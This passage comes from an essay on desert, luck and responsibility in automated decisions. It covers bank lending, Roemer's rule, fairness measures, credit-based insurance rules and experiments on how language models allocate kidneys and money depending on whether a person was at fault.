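Hospitals and kidney exchanges exist to help patients, so there is an obvious reason to design their AI systems to count what patients want. Banks and employers mostly buy software to serve their own interests. How that software uses people's pasts depends partly on whose preferences it satisfies.

### Whose preferences the system serves

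Suppose a bank has enough money for one more loan. It will earn $1,000 in interest if the borrower repays and lose $5,000 if the borrower defaults. When the risk of default is q, the bank's expected profit is

1,000 × (1 − q) − 5,000 × q = 1,000 − 6,000q

Grace has a 5% risk of default and Henry has a 10% risk, so a loan to her is worth $700 to the bank and a loan to him $400. Software that serves only the bank ranks Grace first.

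Grace wants a new kitchen, though her old one works. Henry needs to repair the van he uses for work. Suppose the loan is worth 2 units of satisfaction to her and 12 to him, after allowing for the chance that they can't repay, and each $100 of profit is worth 1 unit to the bank's owners. Lending to Grace then produces 9 units (7 for the owners and 2 for her), and lending to Henry produces 16 (4 for the owners and 12 for him). A system that served everyone affected would choose Henry.

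Similarly, an employer's hiring tool ranks applicants by their predicted job performance. A system that served everyone would also take into account how much each applicant wants the job and how the choice would affect colleagues and customers.

### The same score for different pasts

Now suppose the bank has to choose between Iris and Jack. Iris missed several payments while she was seriously ill. Jack missed just as many because he kept borrowing for holidays he knew he couldn't afford. Each has a 10% risk of default, and each would gain 12 units from the loan. With either of them, the bank expects $400 and the total is 16 units, so neither kind of system has a reason to prefer one to the other.

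A luck egalitarian would favour Iris, because her illness was bad brute luck and Jack's debts were not. Many people who believe in desert would also favour her. But if the illness left Iris with an 11% risk, both kinds of system would put Jack first.

Predicted performance differs from desert, although people often call it "merit", which makes the two sound alike. Desert usually depends on what someone has already done, whereas a bank cares about missed payments only as evidence of what a borrower will do next. A prediction also depends on other people's conduct. If 100 of 1,000 earlier borrowers with records like Jack's defaulted, the bank will put his risk of default at 10%. If 150 of the next 1,000 default, the estimate based on all 2,000 rises to 12.5%, although Jack has done nothing in the meantime.

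Some applicants deserve a job because they worked to become the best candidate, but selecting by qualifications doesn't guarantee that the person chosen deserves it. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a society that lets any child compete to become a warrior, though only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. Even if the contest measures fighting ability perfectly and the winners trained hard, the losers never had the same chance to train.

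Khan and colleagues add that one loss makes the next more likely. A lender that charges a very high rate to someone with bad credit makes it harder for that person to repay. If the high rate helped cause Iris to default, the default would still lower her next score.

### Roemer's rule

The economist John Roemer devised a rule for separating the effects of people's efforts from the effects of their circumstances. It works in four steps:

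1. List the circumstances for which people are not responsible, such as their parents' income, and sort people into types that share the same circumstances. Roemer proposes that societies decide democratically what belongs on the list.
2. Rank people by effort within their own type.
3. For each policy and each effort rank, find the type that does worst at that rank and note its outcome.
4. Average those worst outcomes over all the ranks, and choose the policy with the highest average.

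Roemer ranks people within types because circumstances affect effort too. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Suppose we treat years of education as effort and sex as a circumstance. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so they should have the same prospects. Bob ranks second among the men, so he may end up with a worse job than Alice even though they have the same amount of education.

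A hypothetical public fund that lends to people starting small businesses illustrates how the whole rule works. Half of its applicants come from richer families and half from poorer ones. Within each type, a third made low effort, a third medium and a third high, by the standards of that type. The fund is considering three policies, and the figures are each group's average satisfaction under each one.

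| Policy | Richer type (low, medium, high effort) | Poorer type (low, medium, high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Lend to those likeliest to repay | 40, 60, 80 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Lend to the hardest workers of each type | 30, 45, 60 | 15, 30, 45 |
| Give everyone the same small loan | 32, 32, 32 | 24, 24, 24 |

The poorer type does worse at every rank under all three policies, so Roemer's average uses only that type's figures. Lending to the hardest workers of each type gives an average of (15 + 30 + 45) ÷ 3 = 30.

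| Policy | Sum of all six groups | Worst-off group | Roemer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to those likeliest to repay | 240 | 10 | 20 |
| Lend to the hardest workers of each type | 225 | 15 | 30 |
| Give everyone the same small loan | 168 | 24 | 24 |

A preference-sum rule would lend to the people most likely to repay. A rule based only on the worst-off group would give everyone the same small loan. Roemer's rule would lend to the hardest workers within each type.

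Compared with lending by likelihood of repayment, Roemer's choice leaves richer applicants worse off by an average of 15 units each and poorer applicants better off by 10. The preference-sum rule would therefore make the same choice only if more than 60% of applicants came from poorer families. The proportions don't affect Roemer's rule, because it compares types regardless of their size.

The rule measures effort but doesn't require rewarding it. A policy could reverse the figures in the second row, giving the richer type 60, 45 and 30 and the poorer type 45, 30 and 15. The people who tried least would then do best, yet the average would still be 30. In practice such a policy would discourage people from trying, which is a forward-looking reason to avoid it, but a believer in desert would think it unjust even if everyone kept working.

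The results also depend heavily on the list of circumstances. If the fund sorted people only by family income, applicants who had been too ill to prepare would rank low in their type, as if they hadn't tried. Adding illness to the list would fix this, but each addition makes the types smaller. With enough circumstances, every applicant would be alone in their type and couldn't be ranked against anyone.

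Bob might also complain that he studied two years longer than Anna but gets credit for the same effort. Roemer answers that the amount of effort typical of a type is a fact about the type, and its members aren't responsible for it. This is persuasive when discrimination has kept most women out of education, but less so if men and women differ partly because they want different things.

If surgeons' skill depends on their years of training, a hospital that hired by rank within type might give its patients a less skilled surgeon. Khan and colleagues point out that by the time an automated system compares applicants, it is too late to give them the opportunities they missed. Roemer's rule seems better suited to distributing training, or loans like the fund's, than to filling jobs in which mistakes injure other people.

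### Fairness measures as theories of responsibility

Computer scientists have mostly approached these problems through fairness measures, which are statistical tests of whether a system treats different groups alike. In 2018 Heidari and colleagues showed that several well-known measures rest on assumptions about responsibility. They divide each person's characteristics into those for which the person is accountable and those for which the person is not, and leave it to others to decide which are which. They then define

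advantage = what a person actually gets − what that person should get, given what they are accountable for

On their account, a system provides equal opportunity if people who should get the same have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their race, sex or other circumstances. Different assumptions about what people should get lead to different fairness measures. The main ones for a bank's decisions are as follows.

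| Measure | What has to be equal between groups | Assumption about what people should get |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of applicants approved | Everyone should get the same |
| Equality of odds | The share approved among those who would repay, and among those who would default | It depends on whether they would in fact repay |
| Predictive value parity | The share who would repay among those approved, and among those refused | It depends on what the system predicts |

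Heidari and colleagues connect statistical parity and equality of odds with Rawls's view that equally talented and motivated people should have equal prospects. They connect predictive value parity with Roemer's view, because his view lets the system affect what people should get.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from a richer group, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 from a poorer group, of whom 50 would. If its predictions are perfect, it approves 80 richer applicants and 50 poorer ones. This satisfies equality of odds and predictive value parity but violates statistical parity. Whether the result is fair depends on why the poorer applicants would default more often. If employers pay them less because of their race, it is hard to hold them accountable for the whole difference. Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice can affect the outcomes that are treated as given under equality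 of odds.

Predictions can sometimes be a reasonable guide to responsibility. Heidari and colleagues give the example of drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for the risk they create even though only some of them crash. Which ones crash is largely a matter of luck, so it seems right to treat equally dangerous drivers alike. But the drivers chose to drink, while Iris and Jack pose the same risk to the bank for very different reasons, which a measure based on predicted risk can't distinguish.

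Other researchers had already proved that equality of odds and predictive value parity generally can't both hold. Heidari and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between moral assumptions. When a bank chooses which measure to give up, it is also choosing what to hold its applicants responsible for.

In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) conclude that fairness measures are only weakly connected to theories of justice, less so than earlier work had suggested. They think statistical parity expresses a luck-egalitarian idea, because it disregards differences that come from group membership. Measures such as equality of odds apply equal opportunity to the system's errors. They consider this a mistake because, although people may deserve different amounts of a good, nobody deserves a greater chance of being misjudged.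 They found no existing measure that captures desert itself, need, or priority for the worst-off.

Kuppler and colleagues illustrate the danger of using the wrong measure with an agency that offers training to people who are likely to stay unemployed. If discrimination makes it harder for women to find work, more women will need the training. Statistical parity would make the system predict the same rate of unemployment for both sexes, which would hide the reason for giving women more places. They recommend making predictions as accurate as possible and using a separate rule to decide who gets what.

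A bank could follow this advice by accepting that Iris and Jack are equally risky and adopting a rule that favours people whose risk comes from illness. But to apply the rule, it would have to find out why they missed their payments, and even a perfect prediction of who will default doesn't include the reason.

### When merit justifies existing inequality

In 2021, the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe objected to the idea of merit behind many fairness measures. They argue that under the leading definitions, a decision is unfair only if it treats people of equal "merit" differently, and that merit means whatever serves the decision-maker's aim, such as profit. These definitions can therefore justify any inequality based on merit in this sense.

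In the example of the two groups, suppose the bank used to approve 65 applicants from each by lottery, then bought the perfect software and approved 80 from the richer group and 50 from the poorer. Both methods satisfy equality of odds, but only the software satisfies predictive value parity, because under the lottery about 80% of approved applicants in the richer group repaid, compared with 50% in the poorer group. By that measure lending has become fairer, although 15 loans have moved from the poorer group to the richer one.

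Khan and colleagues describe how a similar process can hide discrimination in hiring. Suppose an investment bank gives women smaller portfolios and slower promotions than men. When a senior job comes up, the men have better records, so a system that compares records accurately will tend to choose a man. The winner gains more experience, which helps him in the next competition. After several rounds, the difference in qualifications seems to explain why men do better, and people forget that unequal treatment caused that difference.

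Kasy and Abebe's objection doesn't show that banks should ignore risk. The lottery would lead to about 45 defaults among 130 loans, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal would have. But the bank prefers safer borrowers because they cost it less, and it would need a different argument to show that they deserve the money more.

### Credit scores and car insurance

American insurance regulators have spent decades debating whether accurate predictions are enough to make prices fair. Since the early 1990s, car insurers have used people's credit histories to predict how much they will claim, and have charged people with low scores more. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the debate in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), drawing on more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings. Insurers argued that it is fair to use any data that predict their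 costs. Most regulators came to accept that credit scores predicted costs, but they also wanted to know why the scores did so.

Insurers suggested that the scores predicted claims because irresponsible people neglect both their debts and their driving. Some regulators suggested instead that people on low incomes tend to have worse credit and also have to claim for small repairs that richer drivers pay for themselves. When a congressman asked a panel of witnesses in 2010 whether the scores predicted accidents as well as claims, one said they had seen no study showing that they did. Policymakers were much more willing to let insurers charge people extra for being irresponsible than for being poor.

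Kiviat found that regulators rejected some data, such as medical debts and credit checks that lenders had made without being asked, because consumers were not to blame for them. Regulators also objected when insurers counted missing information against people, because the lender had failed to report it.

Policymakers also protected conduct they thought sensible. Someone who asks several lenders for a mortgage quote can look desperate for credit in the data, so many states made insurers count a cluster of such enquiries as one. A Michigan legislator whose grandparents had paid cash for everything thought it absurd to charge them more for having little credit history.

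The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, wrote a model law that 29 states had adopted in whole or in part by the time of Kiviat's study. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025) requires insurers to make reasonable exceptions, on written request, for people whose credit has suffered directly from certain events:

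- a catastrophe declared by the federal or state government
- serious illness or injury, including that of an immediate family member
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce, or an involuntary interruption of alimony or support payments
- identity theft
- involuntary loss of a job for three months or more
- military deployment overseas

Insurers can add other events. Iris would qualify for an exception if she applied for car insurance, and Jack would not.

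Luck egalitarianism doesn't fully explain this list, because people choose to divorce and to join the army. Kiviat concludes that policymakers wanted to protect people who had made morally justified choices as well as people who had been unlucky. The list fits better with Eyal's proposal to spare people the bad consequences of choices that weren't wrong.

Policymakers did much less about disadvantages that build up over a lifetime. In a 2007 federal study, more than a quarter of African Americans had scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3% had scores in the highest tenth. NCOIL's members discussed the higher prices that minorities and people on low incomes were paying, but decided not to address them in the model law. An insurer can disregard three months without a job fairly easily, but it is far harder to work out what someone's credit would have been without decades of low pay and discrimination.

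Policymakers also didn't object much to unearned discounts. A driver whose parents paid off all her debts can have an excellent score and a low premium without having earned either. A luck egalitarian would object to her discount as well as to Iris's surcharge. But when a 2006 Oregon ballot measure proposed banning the scores, insurers spent $5 million defending them. In such campaigns they argued that people with good credit shouldn't subsidise people with bad credit, and this proved persuasive.

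An AI system that counted people's preferences about how companies treat others would need to know whether the public agrees with these policymakers. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, asked 1,095 American adults how fair it would be for a car insurer and a lender to use 16 kinds of data each. Although respondents had read that the companies found every kind useful for prediction, they drew strong moral distinctions between them. They mostly agreed about some kinds but held strong, opposing views on many others.

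Respondents' explanations show that blame was only part of their concern. Some asked, much as the regulators had, whether a kind of data lumped together people who were morally different. Others asked whether the data had any logical connection with driving or repaying a loan. Respondents sometimes rated newer records of people's apparently free choices no more favourably than race or sex. The survey included grocery purchases, and although people choose what to buy, it's hard to see why those choices should affect the price of car insurance.

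### Hardship exceptions and hiring rules since 2025

NCOIL readopted its model act on 15 November 2025, but not all states follow it. *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a summary of state laws from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, shows several approaches.

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Alaska | Insurers must make exceptions for the events on NCOIL's list |
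| Louisiana | The list covers medical crises, a spouse's death, identity theft, catastrophes and guaranteeing a business loan, but not divorce or job loss |
| Idaho | The premium for the worst credit can't be more than twice the premium for the best, other things being equal |
| Massachusetts | Car insurers can't use credit information at all |

States also differ in how an exception works. According to a report from the Connecticut General Assembly (2025), the event must have happened no more than three years before the application. Under the Texas Insurance Code's *Extraordinary Events* section (in force in 2026), the insurer either considers only the credit information the event didn't affect or assigns a neutral score.

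Suppose a neutral score would cut Iris's premium from $1,600 to $1,000. If her expected claims cost $1,600, other customers have to cover the $600 difference, or $6 each if there are 100 of them. Most people would probably accept that for someone who had been ill, but they might not accept it for Jack.

Exceptions help only people who ask for them. NCOIL's act makes insurers tell customers that exceptions are available, but it also lets insurers demand documents and proof that the event damaged the customer's credit. Someone recovering from a serious illness may not manage the paperwork. Idaho's cap avoids this problem because it applies automatically, but it protects Jack as much as Iris.

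NCOIL's act covers personal insurance, so it wouldn't help Iris get her loan. Insurers can still charge homeowners more for poor credit in every state except California, Maryland and Massachusetts, according to Hilton (2025) in *'Credit score penalty' doubling the cost of insurance for some, CFA reports*.

Hiring rules more often require employers to ignore a fact than to find out what caused it. Khan and colleagues give the example of New York City, which requires employers to disregard applicants' credit histories. They also discuss an American campaign to stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. If Iris and Jack apply for a job in New York, their missed payments shouldn't count against either of them. The rule makes sense if debts have little to do with the job, because then it doesn't matter who was to blame for them.

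Recent rules on automated hiring, such as the California regulations that took effect in October 2025, concentrate on discrimination between groups. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for them. These rules can help applicants whose circumstances coincide with a protected characteristic, such as a disability, but they offer less to someone who left work for a year to look after a dying friend. A screening tool that marks down gaps in employment may treat that year the same as one spent avoiding work.

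## How language models treat responsibility when they divide scarce goods

Insurers and lenders decide in advance which facts about a person's past their software will use. General-purpose language models usually have no such list, yet people already ask them for advice about medical treatment and money. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a model's answer depends on who was at fault.

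These tests can't show how a system built purely to satisfy preferences would behave, since trained models only roughly approximate one. A model that ignores a patient's drinking may be repeating the advice in medical ethics textbooks, while one that counts it against the patient may be repeating what most people think. The studies measure behaviour that several parts of a model's training could explain.

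An early test measured only whether models could recognise reasonable claims about desert. For *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), paid workers wrote claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". The claims came in groups of four with nearly the same wording, two reasonable and two not, and a model scored only if it classified all four correctly. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. On this task and a similar one about impartiality, the best model scored 59.9%, and 38.2% on a harder set of examples.

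Those models are long obsolete. The task also mixed desert with entitlement, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped claims on which people disagreed. A model could do well by predicting what most people would accept, without having to choose between two people.

### One kidney and two patients

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave models a choice of this kind, using questions that Lok Chan and three co-authors had already asked people. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering), for a total of 19 configurations.

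Two patients need the same kidney, and whoever goes without will probably die within a year. Patient A has no harmful habit, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. In the first experiment, A has already received the kidney because of B's habit, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how responsible B is for three things.

| B's responsibility for | People | Models with extended reasoning | Other models |
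|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Across all 19 configurations, the models' average rating of responsibility for the habit was 4.43, almost the same as people's. Models also responded much as people did when patient B gave up the habit after the diagnosis. Ratings of B's responsibility for not getting the kidney fell by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models, but ratings of B's responsibility for the habit hardly changed.

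In the second experiment, the choice was to give the kidney to A, to B, or to one of them at random. B has now given up the habit, and B's doctor thinks a relapse is unlikely and expects B to live as long as A. The case is therefore almost the same as Ann and Bill's when each would gain 10 units.

People chose A 67.6% of the time and B only 3.2%. Models with extended reasoning chose A 9.4% of the time and those without it 24.7%, and most of the models' other answers were for a random choice. If we count each random choice as an even chance, B has about an 18% chance of getting the kidney based on people's answers and at least a 45% chance based on the reasoning models' answers.

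Models also rated it more unfair than people did to decide on the basis of B's habit, at 5.6 versus 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Hosseini and colleagues call the whole pattern a gap between judgment and consequence, because models hold B responsible about as much as people do but seldom let that affect who gets the kidney. These positions are consistent, since a doctor can think that a patient caused his own illness and still think that the hospital should ignore that.

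Choosing at random is compatible with maximising preference satisfaction here, as it was for Ann and Bill. But a system with that aim alone would have no reason to rate it unfair to consider B's habit. If it also counted what onlookers want, it would probably give the kidney to A, as most people in the human study would. In this experiment, a rule that penalised B would have been closer to public opinion than the models were.

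Not every model fitted the pattern. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people overall but gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of trials, which hardly any people did. Each model had answered questions about many scenarios in one conversation. When the researchers asked each question separately, random choices fell from 83% to 64%, so the long conversations had made models look more uniform than they are.

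### Ignorance and extended reasoning

The scenarios also varied what B knew. In one version, B knew the habit could cause kidney failure. In another, B didn't know but could easily have found out. In a third, B had no easy way to find out. Models chose A 24.2% of the time in the first version and 7.5% in the third. Their ratings of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08 on the 7-point scale.

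People's answers moved in the same direction but much less. The share who chose A fell from about 71% to 62%, and their ratings of responsibility for the kidney failure fell by only 0.4 points. The models were therefore closer than people to Cohen's view that those who knew less when they chose have more cause to complain about the result. But the models' ratings of B's responsibility for the habit itself also fell sharply, from 6.38 to 3.87, which is harder to defend because someone who doesn't know that smoking harms the kidneys still chooses to smoke.

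Part of the difference may come from the format, since each person read only one version while each model saw all of them in one conversation, where the contrast is easier to notice. But the models' ratings also dropped when the researchers asked each question separately. In other versions, either a person or an AI system had wrongly told B that the habit was safe. In both cases, the models answered much as they did when B could not have known.

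Extended reasoning raised models' ratings of B's responsibility on a 5-point scale, by 0.36 points for the organ failure and 0.56 for not getting the kidney, but it also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%. The increase in random choices came mainly from two models. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of choosing A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models seldom chose A in either mode, so their rates could not fall much.

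Hosseini and colleagues also examined the reasoning that five configurations wrote out. In 279 trials, a model rated B highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these, the text described B as responsible and gave fairness as a reason to set that aside. The models therefore probably did not overlook the habit. The written reasons are weaker evidence of why the models chose as they did, because they may not be what produced the answers.

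### Money for people who ask for help

When the scarce good was money, models penalised people for causing their own need. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models short requests for help with rent, medical costs or education, written to resemble real crowdfunding appeals. In one test, each model divided $10,000 among five requests that were identical except for the cause of the problem.

For example, one set of requests comes from someone who has lost the use of a car and most of their work as a result, and is now behind on the rent. One version gives no cause. In the others, the person had an accident, ignored engine trouble, crashed while driving drunk, or did so but has since started counselling. Requests with a stigmatised cause and no sign of reform, such as the drunk-driving version without counselling, received the least of the four kinds that gave a cause. The others received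 more, on average, by the following amounts.

| Cause of the need | Amount above a stigmatised cause without reform |
|---|---|
| Something outside the person's control | $1,160 |
| Stigmatised conduct, followed by steps to reform | $795 |
| An ordinary choice or mistake | $691 |

Someone whose problem had an outside cause therefore received $469 more than someone who had made an ordinary mistake, almost a quarter of the $2,000 each person would get from an equal division. The figure for reform is less reliable because one model, xAI's Grok 4.20, raised the average by giving reformed applicants an extra $3,508. Without that model, the average would be about $590, so reform may not usually make up for the stigma.

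The typical model divided the money equally in only 3% of cases when requests differed in the cause of the need, but it did so every time in other tests, where requests differed only in a name that suggested the applicant's race or gender. The models thus treated fault as a reason to give someone less and treated race and gender as irrelevant, at least when the comparison was this obvious.

Lukk had no human baseline, because nobody asked people to divide money among the same requests. Surveys in Western countries suggest that people think someone deserves less help if their need is their own fault. The models' choices fit this view, but we can't tell whether they are harsher or more generous than people's would be. The spectator experiments can't provide the missing baseline, because they concerned rewards for performance, not blame for hardship. Lukk also warns that agreeing with common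 judgements about who deserves help does not make an allocation just.

### Drinking and other facts about patients

Conduct also counted against patients in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which tested mostly older models, such as GPT-4o. The study described patients by age, how much they drank before diagnosis and number of dependent family members. When two patients differed only in drinking, the models generally chose the lighter drinker, as most people did.

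The researchers also repeated the comparison of eight patients from the study by Freedman and colleagues. People had put more weight on age than on drinking, but many models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the light drinker, so they would give the kidney to a 70-year-old who had had cancer rather than to an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. According to the scores fitted to people's answers, people would make that choice only about 19% of the time.

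Dickerson and colleagues then gave models the option of tossing a coin to choose between patients described by their age, drinking habits and dependents. People used this option fairly often, but most models hardly ever did.

### Why the results conflict

The three studies differ in several ways that might explain why models mostly ignored fault in one of them and not in the others.

| Study | Scarce good | Information about prospects | Neutral option | Usual result |
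|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Kidney | Equal for both patients | Random choice | Random choice |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Kidney | None beyond the patients' descriptions | Coin toss, in some tests | Lighter drinker favoured |
| Lukk | Money | None beyond the requests | Equal shares | More for people not at fault |

The option of choosing at random can't be the whole explanation, because models in the other two studies had a neutral option and seldom used it when conduct differed. Hosseini and colleagues also tried other wordings of the neutral option with five models. The models picked it 79.3% of the time when it was worded "decide randomly", 73.5% when it was "flip a coin" and 59.1% when it was "decline to choose".

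Without extended reasoning in either test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose at random every time it had to allocate a kidney, but gave more money to people whose need had an outside cause. Differences between newer and older models therefore can't explain the contrast between kidneys and money. Newer models may still behave differently from older ones, and only Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both kidney studies.

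Models don't seem to ignore fault just because a life is at stake, though that would fit the contrast with money. Dickerson and colleagues were also allocating kidneys, and most models in the Hosseini study chose at random even when the treatment was a hip replacement, which nobody needed to survive.

An allocator can also divide money, unlike a kidney. Someone could think that a careless mistake justifies losing $469 but not dying, much as critics of luck egalitarianism think it too harsh to abandon a reckless driver. This may partly explain Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour, but it does not explain why the models in the Dickerson study favoured lighter drinkers with only one kidney to give. An experiment could test the idea by letting models set unequal odds, such as a 60% chance for A and 40% for B, but none of the three studies did this.

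The information about patients' prospects seems to explain more. Only Hosseini and colleagues stated that the patient with the harmful habit would do just as well after treatment. In the Dickerson study, a model could treat heavy drinking as a sign that the new kidney would not last as long. It would then put the lighter drinker first because it expected that patient's kidney to last longer, just as Ann comes first when Bill is likely to relapse.

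Hosseini and colleagues give a slightly different explanation. They say patients in the Dickerson study also differed in other ways, such as age, which gave the models a legitimate reason to choose between them. But in nine of the 14 pairs in the study's main experiment, the patients differed in only one way, and the models still favoured the lighter drinker when that difference was drinking. The models must therefore have treated heavier drinking either as a fault or as a sign of something else.

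The hip replacement cases give some support for this. In that scenario, smoking did not cause the patient's condition, but it made infection and slow healing more likely after surgery. Models chose the non-smoker in 23% of hip cases, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer. The difference was not statistically significant across models and came mostly from a few of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning never chose the non-smoker for a kidney but chose the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases.

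Predictions about how people will fare may also explain much of the reward for reform in the money test. Someone who has started treatment for alcoholism is more likely to keep a job and a home, so the same money may do more good. Lukk changed the instructions for a smaller set of requests, with the following effects on the typical model.

| Instruction | Extra for an outside cause over an ordinary mistake | Extra for reform |
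|---|---|---|
| Fund by priority | $165 | $100 |
| Fund by priority, meaning who would benefit most | $280 | $433 |
| Fund by priority, meaning who most deserves support | $381 | $467 |

Asking about benefit raised the reward for reform almost as much as asking about desert did. For outside causes, asking about desert had a clearly larger effect, so blame probably matters more there. Forecasts may also play a part, since a model might expect someone who ignored engine trouble to manage money badly. To separate blame from forecasts, researchers would need to give the same models the same requests with and without a statement that everyone would benefit equally.

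The same ambiguity arises in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which had 20 models hand out work to a group of smaller models while seeing how well each had done so far. All 20 distributed the work less equally than random assignment would have. They may have been rewarding merit, or choosing whoever was likely to do the next task well, since past success was the best guide to that.

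People mix blame with forecasts too. *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* reports that some focus group participants wanted to use patients' fault only as a rough guide to how much those patients would benefit. The format of a question can also affect answers. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* suggests that responsibility seems more relevant to doctors in detailed cases where one patient's gain is another's loss. Yet most people in Chan and co-authors' study still favoured A after reading that both patients had the same prospects. Unless they doubted what they had read, they were giving weight to past conduct itself, which most of the models did not do in the same case.

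### The influence of training

Training on human feedback may explain some of the preference for random choice. Raters tend to mark down answers that look discriminatory, and Hosseini and colleagues think this plausibly encourages models to give everyone an equal chance. They doubt that it explains the whole preference, because models also rate the penalty for B as unfair and choose at random slightly more often after extended reasoning. But the same training could also have shaped the models' ratings and reasoning, so these findings are weak evidence that something else is involved.

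The results of the money test fit the idea that developers have trained models to avoid particular kinds of bias. For example, models divided the money equally between people of different races, but unequally between those who were to blame for their need and those who were not. Lukk points out that equal treatment may also be correct when people differ only in race or gender. Researchers would need a model with public training data and methods to find out which part of training matters.

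Developers can change how models treat conduct without knowing why the models treat it that way. Dickerson and colleagues further trained four small open models on 3,960 human choices about who should receive a kidney. Before this training, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did. Afterwards, they chose the lighter drinker about as often as people did. Neither these human choices nor the survey answers used to adapt the kidney exchange recorded people's reasons.

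Results from short scenarios may not carry over to real cases. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank households in St. Louis that needed help with homelessness, using the households' answers to official questionnaires. In simpler comparisons between two households, the models had chosen much as members of the public did. But their rankings of the real households differed between models and even between runs of the same model, so a household near the top in one run could be much lower in the next.

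## Whether an automated system should judge desert, and how it could

Rankings that change from one run to the next, as they did in St. Louis, are a good reason not to let a model decide who deserves help, but they don't cast doubt on whether some people deserve it more than others. Someone can think that a neglectful son deserves nothing from his mother's estate and still not want courts to rewrite wills for that reason. Conversely, a hospital may need to check what patients did even if it gives no weight to desert. Peter Singer's policy on vaccination and hospital beds requires such checks, although his reasons for it concern its future effects.

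### What an assessor has to judge

Knight argues that an assessor must first decide whether a person can be held responsible for an act, and then judge how good or bad the act was. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat can be held equally responsible for keeping the promise, forgetting it on some days or deliberately breaking it, but these deserve very different responses. The second judgement needs a standard, and a system that scored people highly for looking after their own finances would measure prudence rather than desert.

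Even the first judgement can require a lot of information. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, imagines a man with lung cancer who started smoking as a soldier. If his treatment depended on whether he was responsible for his illness, officials would have to decide whether he should have resisted smoking more strongly. They would have to consider pressure from other soldiers and from advertisers, how much smoking calmed him in combat, and what help he had to stop after the war. She calls such judgements "grossly intrusive" and thinks they interfere with privacy.

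Anderson also argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that the policy limits liberty. If people can get an important benefit only by having used their opportunities as somebody else thinks they should, they have to live by that person's judgement instead of their own. She also doubts that the policy would make anyone more responsible, because it rewards people for presenting themselves as helpless, and a sad story is easier to produce than useful work. If the assessor were automated, claimants could also share the stories that had worked on it.

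### Having to prove a failure

*What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (Firth, 2013) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's example of someone who can't find work when jobs are plentiful. To get benefits, this person has to convince officials, and admit to himself, that he tried his best and still failed where others succeeded easily. Wolff thinks this truthful admission would be shameful even in an ideal egalitarian society, and he takes that as a reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

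Anderson makes a similar objection with imaginary letters from a "State Equality Board". One letter tells people without marketable talents that the productive will make up for their misfortune by sharing what they produce. She argues that keeping the letters secret would not help, because the insult lies in the reason for the payment.

Automating the decision would not change that reason. It might help with another of Wolff's complaints, that officials often treat claimants very rudely, and some people may find it easier to admit a failure to a machine. But claimants would still have to prove their claims repeatedly, which can make them feel distrusted.

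Firth replies that shame depends on what people believe. We feel ashamed when we think we lack something we need in order to have value as a person. In a society that fully accepted egalitarian principles, nobody would think a person's value depended on marketable talent, so admitting that you lacked it need be no more shameful than revealing your blood type.

This reply is less useful for a system that judges desert. Firth applies it only to natural talents, not to traits such as laziness, for which she thinks people can fairly be held responsible. An assessor of desert would ask about those very traits. Her reply also concerns an ideal society, whereas today's claimants would have to reveal their failures to people who may well look down on them. Wolff later explored gentler methods, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling, but warned that putting an ideal theory of equality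 into practice without much further thought is likely to go badly wrong.

Anderson treats these problems as evidence that luck egalitarianism is mistaken. A luck egalitarian could instead say that the theory is right about fairness, but that respect for people limits how far a state may pursue it. Firth points out that this reply concedes a conflict between fairness and respect. I think a believer in desert can accept the conflict, since there are many facts about people that nobody is entitled to investigate. The objection is much stronger against judging a patient's drinking than against judging work that a colleague did in full view of the office.

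### Whether more data would make the judgement fairer

One reply to Anderson is that institutions already judge people, and do it badly. Iris's missed payments lower her credit score because the scoring system has no record of her illness. A system that could read her medical history might treat her more fairly.

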